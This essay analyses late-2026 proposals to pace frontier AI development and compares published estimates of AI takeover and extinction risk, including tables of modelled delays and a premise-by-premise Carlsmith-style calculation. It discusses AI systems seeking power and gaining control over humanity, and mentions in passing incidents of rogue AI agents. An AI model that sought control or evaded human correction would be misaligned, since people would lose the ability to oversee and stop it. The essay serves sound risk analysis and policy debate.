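By August 2026 some people already thought the race had eased. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused", though there was no formal agreement. The White House was planning to vet the most capable models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry body to test them.

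"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI company staff, has a similar title to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay Amodei published on 12 September. Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace should slow and promised to make the same commitment on evaluators.

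The US government did not agree to slow AI development. In late September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord could help people notice problems, but it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not oblige anyone to stop.

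The talks with China are at an early stage. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Such a channel could save days after an incident, when each side might suspect the other of an attack, but it does not limit what either side can build.

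European leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November, where Hinton briefed them on the risks. The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* reports that the meeting followed a series of incidents involving rogue AI agents. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026), the leaders called for Europe to adopt AI faster while continuing to contain its dangers. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that they also discussed international safeguards for advanced systems, and that António Costa, who chairs the European Council, named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places to pursue them.

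EU leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The 12-week gap is normal for a summit, but AI time horizons will grow by about 70% in that period if they double every 3.6 months. Europe has more influence over AI than its own AI companies give it, because the world's most advanced chip factories depend on machines from the Netherlands.

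On 30 November Amodei went further and asked for federal legislation. Among other things, it would let the government block dangerous training and would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed adjustable limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, but UA.News notes that they did not explain governments' role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, which may give such a law a better chance, though Trump could still veto it.

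### How much time a slowdown could buy

If one developer slows down and its rivals don't, the delay lasts only until the next developer catches up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Those leads roughly limit a slowdown by one US company to a few months, and a slowdown by all of them to six to 12 months.

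| Who slows down | Longest delay before someone else catches up |
|---|---|
| The leading company | A few months |
| All the leading US companies | Six to 12 months |
| The US and Chinese companies together | As long as the agreement holds and no other country catches up |

A delay of one or two years would therefore almost certainly require China's participation. This is the strongest form of the argument that slowing one developer helps its rivals. That argument matters for loss of control mainly if the rival that catches up is less careful. If the rival is equally careful, the slower company loses money and the world gains a little time. The limits in the table may also be too low, because followers learn from the leader's products and would have less to copy if it stopped. Mowshowitz thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up during a pause and too little about theft, which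 could eliminate a lead immediately.

Christiano proposes slowing development now, before the systems are dangerous enough to be worth stealing, and using the time to improve security. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said, according to Gibbs. He thinks one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad situation is for an adversary to get the technology before the United States concludes that further development is unsafe. Amodei thinks stopping development entirely is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build such AI first and because the benefits are so large.

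Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead. They would pause development at once to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, they would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

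They have also modelled how much the current proposals would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days before each new model can help with research | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same model, a six-week delay to one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the later run starts with better methods. A waiting period does more because it applies again to every new AI model. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the measures stay in force. None of these delays would be likely to push an event past 2031 or 2036 unless it was going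 to happen just before then.

A delay of one or two years would matter more. Suppose that, from the start of 2027, there is a 10% chance each year that people lose control if they haven't already, and that a slowdown removes this risk while it lasts.

| | Lost by the end of 2031 | Lost by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 41% | 65% |
| One-year delay | 34% | 61% |
| Two-year delay | 27% | 57% |
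| Two-year delay, after which the yearly risk is half as large | 14% | 34% |

The 10% is an assumption chosen to illustrate the pattern. A two-year delay cuts the five-year risk by about a third but the ten-year risk by only about an eighth, because it mostly postpones the danger. To reduce the ten-year risk substantially, people would have to use the extra time to make AI safer or get better at stopping it.

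People could also waste a pause in training. If companies kept building data centres during a two-year pause, and computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, they would resume training with about 11 times as much capacity. Progress might then be faster than it would have been without the pause, leaving people less time to notice the next problem. An agreement that also limited new computing capacity would avoid much of this, but chipmakers and their customers would have to give up far more revenue, and governments would have to inspect construction sites as well as laboratories.

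## How likely people say it is and how the estimates are built

Published estimates of the risk that AI will take control range from zero to near certainty. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement, but much of it arises because the estimates refer to different events, cover different time periods or assume different conditions.

### The figures and where they come from

Christiano's written figures are the most exact. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), dated 9 September, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called this an "all-things-considered" risk, so it allows for whatever he expects companies and governments to do. The figures imply that he expects the yearly risk to rise to about 6% in the second and third years, because a constant 4% a year would come to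 less than 12% over three years.

In Toronto in November, Christiano said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He did not say by when, and he hoped the real chance was much lower because he did not expect developers to go that fast. This estimate is compatible with the 15% figure. For example, if the risk were 50% with an all-out race and 5% without one, a 22% chance of such a race would give an overall risk of about 15%.

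A week later he told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The headline is more definite than his statement. Anything above about 3% is closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%, so even his September figure would fit what he told Patel. But his estimate probably did rise. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that his view of how quickly things could go had changed greatly because of AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science and the evidence of faster progress at Anthropic. Infobae reports that within two months he had raised the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds.

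Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, posted an open letter to his family on Thanksgiving Day, 26 November. Webdunia's *‘2027 में कोविड से भी बड़ा संकट ला सकता है AI'* reports that he compared the chance of humanity being destroyed or disempowered by the end of 2030 to a coin flip, unless developers deliberately slow down. He also gave a 5–20% chance that his family would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027 because AI had taken over or badly disrupted life. InKhabar's *2027 में Covid से बड़ी तबाही! बचा कर रखें खाना और कैश* notes that these are his own guesses.

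Other well-known estimates concern extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X in September that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* quotes the post and adds that he considered the risk from current models low. In October, Alex Turner put the chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years at one in three, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, Hinton gave 10–20% for extinction within three decades, which 24sata's *Umjetna inteligencija predviđa budućnost. Dio scenarija je jako uznemirujuć* cites from the Guardian.

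Elon Musk predicted on a podcast in July 2026 that people would lose control to AI by 2036. Ada Derana, a Sri Lankan news site, reports a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but no probability for the loss of control.

Surveys give lower numbers, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records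 on shorter-range questions, was 0.38%.

| Estimate | Event | Date | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026: 4% | Irreversible loss of control | Within one year | None | Personal judgement, in writing |
| Christiano, September 2026: 15% | Irreversible loss of control | Within three years | None | Personal judgement, in writing |
| Christiano, November 2026: about 50% | AI takeover | None given | Developers build AI as fast as they can | Personal judgement, in a lecture |
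| Jurkovic, November 2026: about 50% | Humanity destroyed or disempowered | End of 2030 | No deliberate slowdown | Personal judgement, in an open letter |
| Hubinger, September 2026: over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | None | Personal judgement, in a post on X |
| Turner, October 2026: one in three | AI kills humanity | Within ten years | None reported | Talk, through press reports |
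| Hinton, December 2024: 10–20% | Human extinction | Within 30 years | None | Radio interview |
| Musk, July 2026: no probability | People lose control | By 2036 | None | Podcast, through press reports |
| AI Impacts, 2023: 5% or 10% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None given | None | Survey medians for two wordings |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022: 0.38% or 3% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | None | Medians of superforecasters and AI experts |

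Some estimates imply a date without stating it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Spectator that someone born today probably has a better chance of being killed by AI than of graduating from high school. About 87% of American pupils graduate on time. If Soares meant death before graduation age, and survivors graduate at that rate, his comparison implies a risk of at least 47% over about 18 years.

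### One event reported as another

Press reports often treat superintelligence, takeover and extinction as one event. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. That is different from the chance of takeover, because superintelligence might arrive too late for a takeover that year, or people might keep control of it. NDTV confused superintelligence with takeover in its account of the Alan Turing Institute's report.

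Readers can just as easily miss that extinction is a further step beyond takeover. Paul Christiano wrote in September that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence built without better alignment, and that most people could die if that happened. Mint mentioned the deaths in the headline of its article, *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*.

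Retellings also change conditions and dates. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) opens by applying the coin flip to a "world-ending" takeover "over the next year or so". It drops the condition about racing, adds a date Christiano had not given and describes a worse event. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) keeps a condition but attaches the figure to three years. Wilkins also quotes Christiano as giving perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI will prevent normal life within a year. The 20% figure need not conflict with a 10% risk of takeover, since it includes collateral damage.

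Some reports also changed Hubinger's figure. The day before Christiano's statement, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He gave no probability, and Fortune (2026) reports his date separately from Hubinger's number. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combines the two, which shortens Hubinger's ten years to about four and attributes the result to Coxon. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) changes "greater than 10%" to 10% and adds the condition "without proper safeguards".

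An estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI does not set a minimum for the risk of losing control to it, because AI could cause extinction without taking control. For example, terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone. When Shapira asked a podcast guest, the streamer Destiny, for his "P(Doom)" and told him he could be off by a factor of ten, Destiny asked what event the number was supposed to describe.

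### Carlsmith's method

Most of these people did not publish a calculation, but Carlsmith did in 2021. He assigned a probability to each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to do the same.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and excels at tasks that confer it | 65% | 80% |
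| 2. They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
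| Product | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith's cumulative probability falls from 65% after the first premise to 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and then 5.1% after the sixth. The relevant figure here is 5.4%, because loss of control would be complete if the first five premises held, and the sixth is largely a question of ethics. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Comparing the estimates premise by premise shows where the two sides disagreed, which their totals alone would not. The superforecasters thought dangerous AI more likely to arrive than Carlsmith did, but they doubted that it would do enormous damage and doubted even more that it would gain control. The two sides' estimates for the fifth premise alone differ by a factor of eight.

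### The five premises with numbers

The same method works for the five premises about the next ten years. The values below are invented examples for a sceptic and an alarmed forecaster, and each assumes that the earlier premises hold. The last two columns show what happens to each person's total if they adopt the other's value for that premise alone.

| Premise | Sceptic | Alarmed forecaster | Sceptic's new total | Alarmed forecaster's new total |
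|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI that can do nearly all expert work arrives | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.1% | 8% |
| 2. It improves quickly beyond human level | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 3. It could obtain and hold the means of control | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3% | 7% |
| 4. It seeks control, or people hand it over | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 5. People neither prevent nor reverse this | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6% | 15% |
| **Original total** | **0.4%** | **24%** | | |

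The totals differ by a factor of 67, although no pair of values differs by more than a factor of 3.5. Moderate disagreements on five questions can separate someone who thinks the danger is remote from someone who thinks it is urgent.

Premise 3 changes the result most because the two people disagree about it most. Premise 1 is a close second. Halving any premise's value halves the total, so this ranking depends on the chosen values. If the sceptic gave premise 1 a value of 0.2 instead of 0.3, it would matter more than premise 3.

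Whether AI *could* take control depends only on the first three premises. The sceptic's total for those premises is 2.4%, and the alarmed forecaster's is 50%.

### Whether multiplication understates the risk

Estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of many premises tend to be low, and the writer chooses how many premises to use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's argument differently, for example by listing as a separate precondition that some AI systems know they are AI and can tell whether they are in training. Adding steps doesn't distort the estimate if the forecaster raises the remaining probabilities to match, but people often forget to do this.

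The superforecasters may have had this problem. Multiplying their medians gives 0.2%, but they said 1% when they estimated the whole risk directly. Part of the gap may be statistical, because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the forecasters' individual products.

The error is larger when premises tend to be true together. Suppose a reader gives a 90% chance that the sceptic's probabilities are right and a 10% chance that the alarmed forecaster's are. The reader's overall risk estimate should be 90% of 0.4% plus 10% of 24%, or about 2.7%. If the reader instead averages the two probabilities for each premise, using the same weights, and multiplies the results, the estimate is only 0.7%.

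The second method goes wrong because it ignores how learning that one premise is true should change the reader's estimates for the others. If AI that does expert work arrives, as the alarmed forecaster expected and the sceptic thought unlikely, the reader's confidence in the alarmed view should rise from 10% to 25%. The reader should then assign higher probabilities to the later premises too.

Multiplying the premises also leaves out delegation that happens even if premise 2 is false. If this added a separate 1% chance that people lose control, the sceptic's total would rise from 0.4% to about 1.4%, but the alarmed forecaster's would rise only from 24% to about 25%. People with very low estimates therefore have the most reason to check for ways of losing control that they have left out.

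Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk above 77%, objected that the argument could run the other way, with survival requiring many things to go right. Keeping control might require developers to find a working method of alignment, every leading company to use it, nobody to steal a dangerous model and governments to react in time. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of keeping control would be only 41%. Which version fits depends on whether people would keep or lose control by default, and multiplying probabilities does not settle that.

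### Whether anyone has the expertise

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that stating a probability implies expertise nobody has. Most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed AI cause human extinction, and no field has a record of predicting such events.

Gold is right about how the numbers sound. Christiano agrees that there is no precedent, and said in Toronto that there is no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases whose frequency could show whether the probability is 10% or 50%. The lack of a reference class counts equally against an estimate of 0.1%, so it is not evidence that the risk is low.

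Leaving out the number does not remove the problem either. Carlsmith says he gives probabilities because phrases such as "significant risk" communicate less, and there is good evidence for this. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of their chiefs, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

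The objection is much stronger against estimates very close to 0% or 100%. Windows Central's *AI expert Roman Yampolskiy warns of 99% job loss by 2030* reports that Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance that AI will end humanity at 99.999999%. The remaining one-in-100-million chance of survival is far smaller than the chance that any long argument about the future contains a mistake. Prakash Narayanan's estimate of "literally zero" has the same problem.

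### Shared circles and missed progress

Many of the people with high estimates know one another and read the same evidence. METR, where Jurkovic and Cotra work, began as a project inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Cotra and Carlsmith used to be colleagues at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the superforecasters' review. People who think the risk is high are also more likely to choose to work on AI risk.

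Shared errors greatly reduce how much a group's agreement is worth. If *n* forecasters are equally reliable and each pair's errors have a correlation of *c*, their average is as informative as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth fewer than two independent ones.

This is a reason not to count each person's view as separate evidence, but it does not show that the group is wrong. Some of them know each other because they worked on the same evidence, and METR's staff have seen data from inside AI companies that the superforecasters did not have. The superforecasters were not independent either, since they discussed the questions on a shared platform before giving their final answers. Infobae also reports Gizmodo's remark that some safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them, though Gizmodo thought it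 cynical to consider only that. Employees of AI companies have the opposite financial incentive, because their shares would lose value if governments stopped development.

Forecasters outside this circle have underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

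That record is a good reason to raise their estimates for premises 1 and 2, but it matters less for their estimate of the total risk. In the Good Judgment exercise they already gave capable AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2070. Raising this to 100% would increase the total by only a quarter, unless faster progress also made AI harder to stop. Their total was low mainly because they doubted that AI would gain control, which nobody has a record of predicting. Over ten years the correction could matter much more, because a sceptic who raised premise 1 from 0.3 to 0.9 would triple the total.

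### What a subjective number can be used for

Christiano says in his September statement that his numbers express his beliefs and roughly how large he thinks the problem is. He does not claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates. In Toronto he added that any estimate of the chance of a takeover is a subjective opinion. His 4% is therefore unlike a 4% chance of engine failure based on thousands of flights, and the difference between 4% and 5% is not meaningful.

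Rough estimates can still guide a decision if most of the plausible range leads to the same choice. Suppose a precaution would be worth taking whenever the risk over three years exceeded 1%. Christiano, whose estimate is 15%, and someone whose estimate is 3% could both support it without settling their disagreement. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% would oppose it, and all three would know that they disagreed about the precaution because they disagreed about the size of the risk.

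Changes in one person's estimates of the same event can also be informative, because that person's temperament and definitions mostly stay the same. Christiano's growing concern between September and November is better evidence that something had changed than the gap between his figure and Hinton's, because those two figures are for different events over different periods.

The forecasts will be hard to check. Suppose someone finds Jurkovic's 50% and a figure near zero equally credible. If people are still in control at the end of 2030, that person should raise the chance that the lower figure was right from one in two to two in three, a modest change after four years. And if companies do slow down, Jurkovic's estimate can never be scored, because it applies only to a world in which they don't.
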